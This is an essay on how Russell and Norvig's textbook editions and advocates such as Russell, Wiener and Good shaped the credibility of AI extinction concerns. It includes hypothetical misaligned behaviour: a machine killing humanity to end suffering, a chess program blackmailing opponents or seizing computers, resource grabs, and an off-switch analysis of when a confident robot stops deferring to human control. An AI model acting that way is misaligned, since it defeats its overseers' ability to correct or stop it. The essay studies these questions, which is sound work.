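# How textbooks and prominent researchers' advocacy shape the credibility of AI risk concerns

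## Why a warning's credibility depends on who gives it

The AI risk concerns discussed here are that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They exclude other harms attributed to AI, such as biased decisions, fraud or lost jobs. Mathematicians and computing pioneers raised these concerns in the 1950s and 1960s. Most AI researchers ignored or dismissed them for decades afterwards, but since about 2014 several well-known scientists have publicly endorsed them. These scientists include Stuart Russell, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks, the dominant approach in AI since about 2012).

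A claim's credibility is how far an audience treats it as deserving serious attention, so a researcher can find a warning credible and still think it wrong. An expert endorsement is a public statement by a recognised researcher that a claim is true or deserves serious attention. The early history gives some reason to doubt that endorsements by famous scientists made AI risk concerns credible, because the first people to voice those concerns were already eminent.

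### The early warnings

Alan Turing had laid the theoretical foundations of computing before the war. His talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) argued that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. He gave it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme in which a panel discussed each guest's presentation. The regular panellists included Max Newman, professor of mathematics at Manchester, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

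Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave a much fuller argument. Norbert Wiener was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He argued in part that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, which makes human criticism too late to matter. His main example was IBM's checkers program, which reviewed records of past games and changed the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

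The other part of Wiener's warning was that a machine might pursue the wrong purpose. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, he wrote, it may bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted. People who cannot interrupt a machine therefore need to be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Researchers now call this the alignment problem: making an AI system pursue what people want and not a flawed statement of it.

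Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program and knew it best, published a rebuttal in *Science* that September. In the passage that appears in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer chose. Wiener had already attributed roughly this view to "the man in the street" and rejected it. But he could have accepted Samuel's point about intentions and kept most of his worry, since the bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he specified. Samuel needed to show that programmers can foresee what their specifications will lead to, and the checkers program was awkward evidence for that.

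Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and the fears behind them largely unjustified. He also noted that Wiener had seen no great harm in computers in 1952, partly because Wiener expected them to remain severely limited. "Obsession" is a harsh word for some of Wiener's public statements. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude, and he attributed the danger to intellectual laziness.

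The British mathematician Irving John Good is a stranger case because he warned about ultraintelligent machines but wanted one built. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) described machines designing better machines in an "explosion" that could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He added the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point. A reader in 1965 could easily have remembered the encouragement to build the machine and forgotten the proviso.

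None of the three founded a research programme on the problem, and their eminence alone was not enough to establish a field. Six decades later, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still described AI safety as a "nascent research community" with no independent conference, despite endorsements by Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. AI safety research, which aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems and not to make them more capable, did have regular workshops at the large AI conferences. The long gap has several plausible explanations: researchers had no dangerous system to study, Good mixed his warning with enthusiasm, and the leading expert on Wiener's example wrote in *Science* that Wiener was wrong.

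### Judging a claim that nobody can test

Most warnings about AI risk came before the machines they describe existed. In 1981 Samuel could point to two decades without a catastrophe, but someone who shared Wiener's fears would also have expected no catastrophe from machines that weak. So a researcher who wants to judge the warnings has to work through arguments that draw on economics and philosophy as well as computer science. Most researchers have other work to do, and asking who takes the warnings seriously is a quick way to decide whether to work through the arguments at all.

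Judging a warning by who gives it is not irrational. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a collection of quotations compiled by a group that studies the future of AI, argues for listening to these developers because they often understand the technology best, may see the state of the art before others do, and make decisions that help steer the industry. The same habit counts against people without that standing. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections to AI risk concerns compiled by a critic of those objections, includes the complaint that many leading safety researchers do not write code and so cannot judge the risk. It replies that nobody needs to work in a wet lab to understand the danger of a pandemic from biological weapons. That is a fair point, but biologists who do work in wet labs helped establish what such weapons could do.

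In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that textbooks teach students what their field regards as settled and which problems it regards as worth solving. Authors rewrite them after each upheaval, so that the past looks like steady progress towards the present view. If Kuhn is right, a claim that enters the standard textbook reaches students as part of their subject, and few will ask how it got there. However, his examples were established theories, while AI risk concerns are forecasts, which a textbook may discuss without presenting them as settled.

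Credit in science also goes disproportionately to people who already have it. The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern after the verse in Matthew's gospel about giving more to those who have. His paper *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) describes two papers on which the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby collaborated fully. The journal published them back to back, with Hubby as senior author of the methods paper and Lewontin as senior author of the paper that applied the method. Other scientists had cited the first about 310 times and the second about 525 times, a gap Lewontin and Hubby attributed to Lewontin's greater fame among the geneticists who read them. Merton's cases concern credit for work done, and they do not establish that belief follows fame in the same way.

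Researchers also decide who counts as a member of their field. Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, coined the term boundary-work for efforts to place a claim or a person inside or outside legitimate science. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) applies his scheme to machine learning, and considers whether the mainstream will expel research on the technology's social effects or expand to include it. The scheme also fits AI risk concerns well, though extinction was not the paper's subject. Researchers expel a warning when they compare it to the *Terminator* films, and expand the field to include it when they teach it in an AI course. Gieryn's third form of boundary-work, after expulsion and expansion, is protecting scientists' autonomy. *AI Risk Skepticism* lists an example of this, in which some people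 prefer not to discuss the risk in public in case the discussion leads to regulation or loses the field its funding.

### What an endorsement is worth

All this describes how listeners do respond to standing. A small invented example shows how they should.

Suppose a listener gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, and an expert is three times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false, say 30% versus 10%. Out of 1,000 such claims, 50 are true, and the expert endorses 15 of them. The other 950 are false, and the expert endorses 95. So 15 of the 110 endorsed claims are true, or about 14%. In odds form, the listener multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 19 by three to get 3 to 19.

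The endorsement raises the listener's belief from 5% to about 14%, so the claim is still probably false. That may be enough to make the warning credible, because a 14% chance of a catastrophe deserves attention. If an equally good expert then denies the claim, and is three times as likely to deny it when it is false as when it is true, the listener's belief should fall back to 5%.

A second expert then endorses the claim. If this expert has examined the question separately and is just as discerning, the listener's odds should triple again, to 9 to 19, or about 32%. If the second expert only repeats the first, and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, the listener should stay at 14%. Real cases usually fall in between because prominent researchers read each other's work and talk to each other, so a thousand signatures may provide far less evidence than a thousand independent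 judgments would.

How often a speaker warns matters less than how much more likely they are to warn when the claim is true rather than false. The figures below are also invented and start from the same 5%.

| Who endorses the claim | Chance of speaking out if it is true | Chance if it is false | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in the subject | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| Famous person with no special knowledge | 20% | 20% | 5% |
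| Expert who gains by warning | 60% | 50% | 6% |
| Expert who loses by warning | 10% | 2% | 21% |

The second row is Galanos's complaint, in *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), that the scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs who warned of AI between 2014 and 2018 had undoubted expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. This complaint is hard to apply because people disagree about which expertise is relevant. Someone who builds today's systems knows how they work but may have thought very little about what much more capable ones would do. For example, Samuel knew the checkers program better than Wiener did, but it is less obvious that he knew more about the future of learning machines.

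The last two rows concern interest. Merton noted that the Nobel laureates who told an interviewer that fame attracts undeserved credit had benefited from it themselves, so nobody could attribute their testimony to a grievance. An AI researcher whose warning might bring regulation on the field is in a similar position. The interest of an AI company's head is harder to judge, because a warning might lose the company customers or might advertise how powerful the product is. Listeners who disagree about which is true will disagree about how much weight to give the warning.

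If 20 experts like the one in the first row judge the claim independently, the chance that at least one of them speaks out is about 88% when the claim is false and nearly 100% when it is true. A listener who hears only that "an expert" has issued a warning should therefore raise their confidence in the claim from 5% to just under 6%, because in a field of any size somebody will nearly always issue one. AI Impacts warns of strong selection bias in its own collection for much the same reason. Quoting famous believers or famous sceptics proves little unless the listener also knows what the rest of the field thinks.

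### Evidence of influence, and a rival explanation

The most direct evidence that endorsements changed researchers' minds is the researchers' own accounts of why they changed their views, because nobody else can observe what persuaded them. But memory is unreliable, and a scientist would probably rather credit an argument than admit to following a famous researcher.

Anyone can check what researchers work on and what they sign, but this evidence is harder to interpret. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed research, found a great deal of safety work on immediate problems with current systems, such as making them robust to deliberately misleading inputs. A researcher can do such work for years without believing that AI threatens human survival, so growth in the number of safety papers does not measure belief in AI risk concerns. The number also depends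 on which papers are counted as safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that many safety researchers would probably agree that their field covers any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, but that people often treat some of that research as marginal or outside the field. Signatures are more direct evidence of belief, but signing takes only a minute, and people sign the same statement for different reasons.

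Surveys collect researchers' stated beliefs directly, including those of researchers whom no journalist would quote. The best known are the AI Impacts surveys of researchers who published at leading AI venues, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They are vulnerable to nonresponse bias, which arises when people who answer hold different opinions from those who don't, and to framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. Even a perfect survey would show only what researchers believe, not who or what convinced them.

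That last gap is the main difficulty, because AI improved while the advocates were speaking out. A researcher who began to worry in 2023 had probably heard Hinton's warnings, but had probably also used a chatbot that would have astonished them five years before. The technology had also changed in kind. Samuel's claim that machines do only what programmers instruct is much harder to defend for deep learning than for symbolic AI, the older approach built on logic and explicit rules. In deep learning, training sets the numerical values inside a network, and its builders often cannot explain what those values do.

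*The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (2020), which analysed Twitter data from 2007 to 2018, found that the association of AI with existential risk became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. It attributes the change to experts taking public positions rather than to any actual disaster. This is decent evidence that prominent people can influence public conversation. It is much weaker evidence about AI researchers, who were seeing deep learning succeed firsthand in those same years.

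Progress may also have changed the advocates' own views. Wiener was calm about computers in 1952 but alarmed by 1960, after he had learned of a program that could beat its programmer. Hinton and Bengio changed their views as the systems their own work made possible grew more capable. Where progress persuaded the advocates, advocacy and progress are not competing explanations, because the advocates' endorsement was one of the ways progress changed other people's minds. The effect of reputation alone could be tested by giving two groups of researchers the same argument, under a famous name for one group and an unknown name for the other, and comparing their answers. In the 1960s the field had eminent advocates and weak machines, and little happened, but there has been no period of powerful machines without eminent people warning about them to compare it with.

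## What the standard AI textbook says about risk, edition by edition

Kuhn's claim about textbooks can be tested in AI, because one book has dominated the teaching of the subject for decades. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, published the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995 and the fourth in 2020. They discussed the consequences of success in AI in the final section of the first edition, but moved the discussion to the first chapter of the fourth and added that the field had been working within the wrong framework. The move may mean that AI researchers had come to regard the danger as part of their subject, or only that one of the two authors had.

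### "What If We Do Succeed?"

Russell (2019) writes in *Human Compatible* that a scene in David Lodge's campus novel *Small World* inspired the last section of the 1995 edition, which he and Norvig called "What If We Do Succeed?" In the scene, a young literary theorist asks a panel of leading critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The question dismays the critics, who have thought more about beating each other than about finding the truth. Russell realized he could ask the leaders of AI a similar question, since they had always wanted to build machines as capable as people, or more so, but had hardly considered what would happen if they did. By his account, the section mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion.

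Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, helps to explain why. In 1994 he thought AI could bring enormous benefits, but he also saw the prospect of mass unemployment and a problem of control. He could see why a gorilla might object to its ancestors having produced humans. But gorillas didn't design humans, and he did not yet understand why people would fail to control machines they had designed themselves, so he could raise the question with students but had little to teach them about it. Russell was recalling this more than twenty years later, after becoming a prominent advocate, but his account is believable partly because it doesn't flatter him. He describes his younger self as a straightforward techno-optimist who had given little thought to containment.

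In the preface to the second edition (2003), Russell and Norvig described the last part of the book as covering the philosophical and ethical implications of AI. They put the ethics in chapter 26, *Philosophical Foundations*, alongside the old dispute over whether machines can think. They also argue there that AI is possible by definition, because a computer with *k* bits of storage can hold only 2<sup>*k*</sup> programs and the best one can be found by trying them all. They concede that this may not be feasible for large *k*, and joke that philosophers deal with the theoretical and not the practical. Such a theoretical discussion is an unpromising setting for a warning that readers are supposed to act on.

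### Three and a half pages on the end of the human race

The third edition came out in 2009. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes its treatment of risk at length. In chapter 1, Russell and Norvig report that several leaders of the field wanted to return to the goal of human-level machines. They also describe artificial general intelligence, a young subfield that looked for a single algorithm able to learn and act in any environment. They add that making sure the result is "Friendly AI" is also a concern, but leave the details to chapter 26, after the technical material.

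Section 26.3, "The Ethics and Risks of Developing Artificial Intelligence", has a list of six risks:

- People might lose their jobs to automation.
- They might have too much leisure time, or too little.
- They might lose their sense of being unique.
- Someone might use AI systems for undesirable ends.
- The use of AI systems might leave nobody accountable for what happens.
- The success of AI might mean the end of the human race.

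Each of the first five takes up a paragraph or two, while human extinction takes up about three and a half pages. The discussion of extinction is most of the section and about a third of one per cent of the book, which has more than 1,000 pages.

Russell and Norvig ask whether an AI system is any more dangerous than traditional software, and they consider three ways it might be. One is that it might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system mistakes something harmless for an attack and launches a counterattack that kills billions. This is a real danger, but a conventional program with a faulty sensor could do the same, so the example does little to show that AI is more dangerous.

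Designers might also give the system the wrong utility function, the formula that scores outcomes and that the system tries to maximise. Russell and Norvig imagine a machine designed to minimise total human suffering over time. People find ways to suffer even in paradise, so if a year there scores −1, a thousand years score −1,000, while a world without people scores 0. The machine therefore scores highest by killing everyone as soon as possible. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, the designers get exactly what they specified. Probably nobody would use so crude a formula, but that leaves open how anyone would know that a more elaborate one was safe.

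The danger they consider most serious, and unique to AI, is that a learning system might develop behaviour nobody intended. Here they quote Good on the ultraintelligent machine, including his proviso that it must be docile. One commenter on the LessWrong post had apparently never noticed the proviso before, and found that several websites left it out when quoting Good.

Russell and Norvig take their remedy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had spent years arguing that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. In their summary, he holds that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. A fixed utility function is inadequate because people's views of right and wrong change. A very powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the day would now be fighting to bring back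 slavery. A utility function that evolves is also risky. The machine might learn that people think it acceptable to kill annoying insects because insect brains are so primitive, and then decide that it may kill humans because their brains are primitive compared with its own.

They also cite the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that even an innocuous chess program could endanger society, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who made a similar suggestion. Minsky imagined a program that is told to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and takes over the Earth's resources to build computers that might help. Russell and Norvig conclude that a program that can learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if its purpose is harmless.

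People who already shared these worries were delighted. One LessWrong commenter called the textbook's coverage the biggest boost to the legitimacy of Friendly AI that they could think of. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, a 2013 post by the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, welcomed the mainstream academic exposure. But another commenter doubted that Russell and Norvig had read Yudkowsky correctly. Russell and Norvig describe his challenge as one of "mechanism design", the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested parties produce a good result, and mention checks and balances. The commenter thought this implied several agents keeping each other in line, which was not Yudkowsky's proposal. When someone replied that an introductory textbook may use terms loosely, the commenter pointed out that the same book explains mechanism design at length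 in chapter 17.

All this is good evidence that advocates thought the textbook gave them credibility, but neither post contains much about whether AI researchers thought so.

### A new definition of the problem

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* appeared in April 2020. In section 1.1.5, before covering the history of the field, Russell and Norvig describe what they call the standard model, in which people give a machine a fully specified objective and the machine pursues it. This works for chess or for finding the shortest route, where the objective comes with the task.

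It works much less well for driving. Any trip carries some risk of injury, so a car with safety as its only goal would stay in the garage. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk a trip is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake for its passenger's comfort. Engineers who get this wrong in a laboratory can reset the system and try again, but once the system is deployed, a wrong objective does harm. Russell and Norvig argue that the harm grows with the machine's intelligence.

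Russell and Norvig argue that even chess can go wrong if the machine can reason and act beyond the board. It might blackmail or hypnotise its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle during the opponent's thinking time, or take over other computers to get more processing power. The machine would be working as designed, because its only objective was to win. But the example depends heavily on the machine having such broad abilities. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s without trying any of this, because they consider only chess moves. So a sceptic can accept everything Russell and Norvig say about objectives and still doubt that broadly capable machines are coming soon.

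They conclude that the standard model is "inadequate". They do not expect anyone to solve what they call the value alignment problem by writing a better objective. Instead, they propose that the machine should pursue people's objectives while being uncertain what those are. Such a machine would have reason to act cautiously, ask permission, learn from people's choices, and accept human control.

In Section 1.5, Russell and Norvig discuss the larger fear of losing control to a more intelligent species, which they call the gorilla problem, and quote warnings from Turing and Wiener. They concede that perhaps people should stop work on AI if success means giving up control over the future. But they then contrast AI with a black box from outer space, which people would be wise to open with caution. They argue that because people design AI systems themselves, a machine that took control would be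 the result of a design failure.

This is a clever argument to put to engineers. Russell and Norvig accept something close to Samuel's premise, that a machine puts out only what people put in, and conclude that engineers are responsible for the danger. The argument's weak point is the word "design", which fits deep learning poorly. A trained network that its builders cannot explain is closer to the box from outer space than Russell and Norvig allow.

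The LessWrong post that reproduces these passages emphasizes that the authors first surveyed what Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro thought, and later spoke for themselves. That change is real, but the post slightly overstates it, because the machine that ends suffering by ending humanity was already the authors' own example in 2009. Their recommendations changed more. In 2009 they recommended safeguards for programs that learn, while in 2020 they wanted to replace the definition of the task that most of their own book teaches.

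They openly admit that this is awkward. They write that nearly all AI research has taken place within the standard model, so nearly all the technical material in the edition reflects it. In the edition sold outside the United States, the section on risks and benefits starts on page 49 and ends by page 52, and the section on unknown preferences runs from page 543 to page 547. A much longer section on the ethics of AI begins on page 1037, in a chapter whose title now includes "safety". Pearson, the publisher, lists privacy, fairness and the future of work alongside safe AI among the edition's new topics, so much of the added space goes to harms other than extinction.

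The replacement is also mainly Russell's own idea. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), an article in *Daedalus*, presents the uncertain machine as a model he is proposing. The textbook presents the same idea as the new formulation that "we need". Textbook authors often favour their own research, but a student who meets the proposal in chapter 1 could easily take it for the settled view of the field.

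Russell and Norvig also explain why the concerns spread, citing advances in deep learning, books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and public statements by Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Martin Rees and Elon Musk. The four speakers are a physicist, an astronomer and two businessmen, and none is an AI researcher. Russell and Norvig cite both of the rival explanations, progress and famous advocates, but do not say which mattered more.

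### The off-switch example

The new framework gave the authors a result that students could check, which they had lacked in 1995. They say in the introduction to *Artificial Intelligence* that a later chapter shows that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. Russell had worked on the problem with colleagues including Anca Dragan, one of the edition's contributing writers.

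The reasoning needs only a little arithmetic. The figures here are invented. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that its owner wants them gone, which would make the action worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 chance that she wants to keep them, which would make it worth −10. The robot cares only about what the outcome is worth to her. It has three options:

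- It can throw out the papers at once. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 on average.
- It can switch itself off. This is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she wants the papers gone she lets it continue, for +10, and if she wants to keep them she switches it off, for 0. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring to the owner is worth 4 more than the best the robot can do alone, and all of that gain comes from avoiding a 0.4 chance of losing 10. The robot lets her reach the switch because she has information it lacks, not because anyone gave it a rule about obedience.

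The gain shrinks as the robot becomes surer that she would approve:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is certain of what its owner wants gains nothing by deferring to her. It has no reason to resist her yet, since it expects her to agree, but the slightest inconvenience in waiting for her would make it go ahead without her.

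In general, let *U* be the unknown value of the action to the owner. A robot that decides alone gets either the average value of *U* or zero, whichever is larger:

$$\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

A robot that defers gets the better of *U* and zero in each case separately, and averages afterwards:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,\,0)]$$

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, and it is larger only when *U* could be either positive or negative. If the robot knew that the action was worth either +2 or +10, it would be uncertain about the owner's preferences but would gain nothing by asking, because she would say yes in both cases. The short statement in the introduction is therefore slightly too broad, since the robot gains from asking only if it is uncertain whether she wants the action at all.

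The calculation also assumes that the owner knows what the action is worth to her and always chooses accordingly. Suppose she makes the wrong choice some fraction *e* of the time, whether the action is good or bad for her. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10*e*. If she is wrong one time in five, it is worth 4, which still beats acting alone. If she is wrong two times in five, it is worth 2, and the robot has no reason to consult her. In this example, the robot defers only while it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than its own plan is, so a robot that is 95% sure of its plan stops deferring once her error rate reaches 5%.

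This result is uncomfortable because a robot that has studied its owner for years will be unlikely to defer to her when it thinks she is making a mistake. A robot that is confident and wrong is worse still, because the calculation depends entirely on the robot's own beliefs and offers no protection when they are badly mistaken. Russell and Norvig acknowledge related difficulties. The human mind is complicated, so people's preferences are hard to infer from their choices, and those preferences may be inconsistent, individually or as a group.

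Still, the example probably did more for the credibility of AI risk concerns than another quotation from Wiener would have. It doesn't assume a robot with a will of its own, and a teacher can set it as homework. Even a student who doubts that superhuman machines will ever exist can check every step. The student learns that a certain kind of uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept control. Researchers would still have to find out how to build a capable machine with that uncertainty, and no calculation of this kind can show whether machines without it are likely to cause a catastrophe.

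### Other textbooks

Russell and Norvig cover the whole of AI, and students who specialise move on to other books. The best-known deep learning textbook of the 2010s was *Deep Learning* (2016) by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. Its twenty chapters run from linear algebra to generative models, and none is about risk. The book teaches methods, and a chapter on the fate of humanity would have been out of place. The omission is a poor guide to what its authors came to think important, since Bengio later became one of the most prominent people to endorse AI risk concerns and Goodfellow was a contributing writer for Russell and Norvig's fourth edition.

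*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* is the standard text on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the final chapter of the second edition (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto cite Wiener and discuss how a learning system can find unexpected ways to collect its reward, some of them dangerous. They compare these hazards with ones that engineers already manage in related fields such as control engineering, and they look to extend that practice. Russell and Norvig start from much the same problem but conclude that the field should change its basic framework.

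AI safety now has its own textbooks, including *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025), which is free to read. Such books can cover the subject at far greater length than Russell and Norvig do, but their readers have usually chosen to study safety, and many will already have been worried about it. Russell and Norvig can reach students who signed up to learn about search algorithms, so their textbook is more likely to change the minds of people with no prior interest in AI risk.

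### How far the book reaches, and what that proves

The book is widely used. AI4K12, a project on AI teaching in schools, calls it the standard textbook for undergraduate courses. Five Books, a book recommendation site, notes that it is among the top-ranked AI texts in the Open Syllabus Project, which collects university reading lists. More exact figures appear in the two posts on the third edition, the author's note in Penguin's edition of Russell's *Human Compatible*, and Wikipedia's article on the textbook.

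| Date | Universities using the book | Citations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,200 | 25th most-cited publication in computer science | *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* |
| October 2013 | 1,200 | 22nd most-cited | MIRI |
| About 2020 | Over 1,300, in 118 countries | Not given | Russell |
| 2023 | Over 1,500 | Over 59,000 on Google Scholar | Wikipedia |

These are counts of universities, and class sizes vary enormously. Russell's AI course at Berkeley had 25 students in 1990 and more than 900 by 2019. The counts also don't show which edition teachers use or which chapters they skip. Researchers may cite the book for a search algorithm without having read the chapter on ethics.

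There is some evidence that students encountered the chapter itself. A computer science course at Swarthmore College posted *Philosophical Foundations* as a reading, apparently in 2016. It was the 2003 version, from before Russell and Norvig added references to Yudkowsky and Omohundro, and it may have been for a class on whether machines can think. One of the LessWrong commenters advised people outside the field to read the first two chapters and the last two and skim the rest, but AI students preparing for an exam have good reason to concentrate on the chapters in between.

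For that reason, the move to chapter 1 may matter more than any change in the number of pages. A course that starts at the beginning of the fourth edition reaches the value alignment problem before its first algorithm. A researcher could test whether this affects what students think about the risk by surveying them before and after the course, both in courses that kept the third edition and in courses that switched to the fourth. Adoption figures don't measure students' views. The text is also out of date. Russell and Norvig finished the fourth edition more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and Pearson was still selling it in May 2026, which suggests that no fifth edition had replaced it.

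The dates are evidence against a large early effect. The leading textbook had included the question of what success would bring since 1995, yet Russell writes that when the third edition came out, the people who thought superhuman AI might be a bad thing were still mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers. A slower effect is possible, because an undergraduate who read section 26.3 in 2010 would probably not have published research until several years later. By then, that person would also have seen deep learning succeed and heard Hawking and Musk on the news, so the textbook's influence would be hard to isolate.

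Russell put his name to three and a half pages on the end of the human race in the textbook's 2009 edition, but he says he became convinced only by 2013 that the issue belonged in the mainstream of AI and might be the most important question facing humanity. He said so publicly in 2014, six years before the fourth edition, so that edition's treatment of the risk, the textbook's strongest, cannot have been what changed his mind.

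## Stuart Russell's public warnings and how machine learning researchers received them

A few years before Russell began warning publicly about AI, researchers in the field had looked into concerns about its risks and decided to reassure people about them. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to study the long-term future of AI. The panel's conclusions are a useful baseline because they record what eminent researchers thought before Russell spoke out.

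### The panel of 2008–09

AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Sebastian Thrun, but not Russell. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, welcomed the symbolism but saw no further similarity between the meetings. The biologists had faced sudden advances and a recent moratorium, while AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

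One of the panel's three subgroups considered loss of control. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion (the runaway self-improvement Good had described) and about large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Panellists still wanted research on how to verify what complex systems might do, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. The subgroup also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

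This was boundary-work in Gieryn's sense. Horvitz and Selman attributed the fears to lay people, futurists and science-fiction authors. They named Ray Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov but not Wiener, Turing or Good. They explained little about why the scientists were comfortable, apart from the slow pace of progress.

There was also some disagreement behind the word "overall". David McAllester, a machine learning professor in Chicago, chaired the group on long-term control, according to the blogger Scott Alexander. McAllester thought it inevitable that machines would one day design better versions of themselves, and had called this "incredibly dangerous". Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that a project to study the effects of AI over the next century grew out of the panel.

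### From a conference hall to the newspapers

Russell put his case to AI researchers before he put it to the public. On 9 August 2013 he chaired the panel "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Beijing. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013), the Oxford research centre where one of the panellists worked, described IJCAI as the main international gathering of AI researchers.

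In the opening slides of *The Future of AI*, Russell started from the field's own ambition to make systems as intelligent as possible. He argued that progress was accelerating and that an industrial and military race was under way. He wrote that success would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last".

Joanna Bryson, a panellist who had written about the ethics of AI since 1996, described the discussion a few weeks later in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013). She remembered about 45 minutes of "intense but cordial" argument, partly over whether humanity ever faces existential threats. One optimist objected that past catastrophes had wiped out only some group of people, not everyone. Bryson answered that groups were getting bigger. Russell urged AI researchers to get their act together as scientists working on biological weapons had, and to do better than physicists had.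 Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car, was extremely optimistic and seemed to want people not to be afraid.

The panel was on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talks, and the speakers had wondered whether anyone would come. The hall was full, fuller than for many of the plenary sessions. Bryson concluded that people on the engineering side of AI really cared about the topic. That may well be true, though people also attend talks to hear arguments they expect to reject.

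Russell's line about the biggest event in history reached a much larger audience eight months later. In April 2014 he published an article with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, which took the new film *Transcendence* as its starting point. The text reproduced in Stop Killer Robots' *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* nearly repeats the sentence on Russell's slides, but adds that success might be the last such event "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". *The Independent* printed the article (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*) under a headline that named only Hawking. This fits the pattern Merton described, in which the most famous collaborator gets the credit, since Russell was the only AI researcher among the four and had already used the line in front of a hall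 full of his colleagues.

The four scientists compared humanity to people who receive a text message from a superior alien civilisation saying it will arrive in a few decades, and who reply that they will leave the lights on. They also complained, in a passage quoted in a blog post of that month, *We should take Skynet seriously*, that there was little serious research on the subject outside four small non-profit institutes. One of these was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whose advisers included Hawking, Russell and Tegmark. A sceptical reader could fairly object that they were recommending institutions they belonged to.

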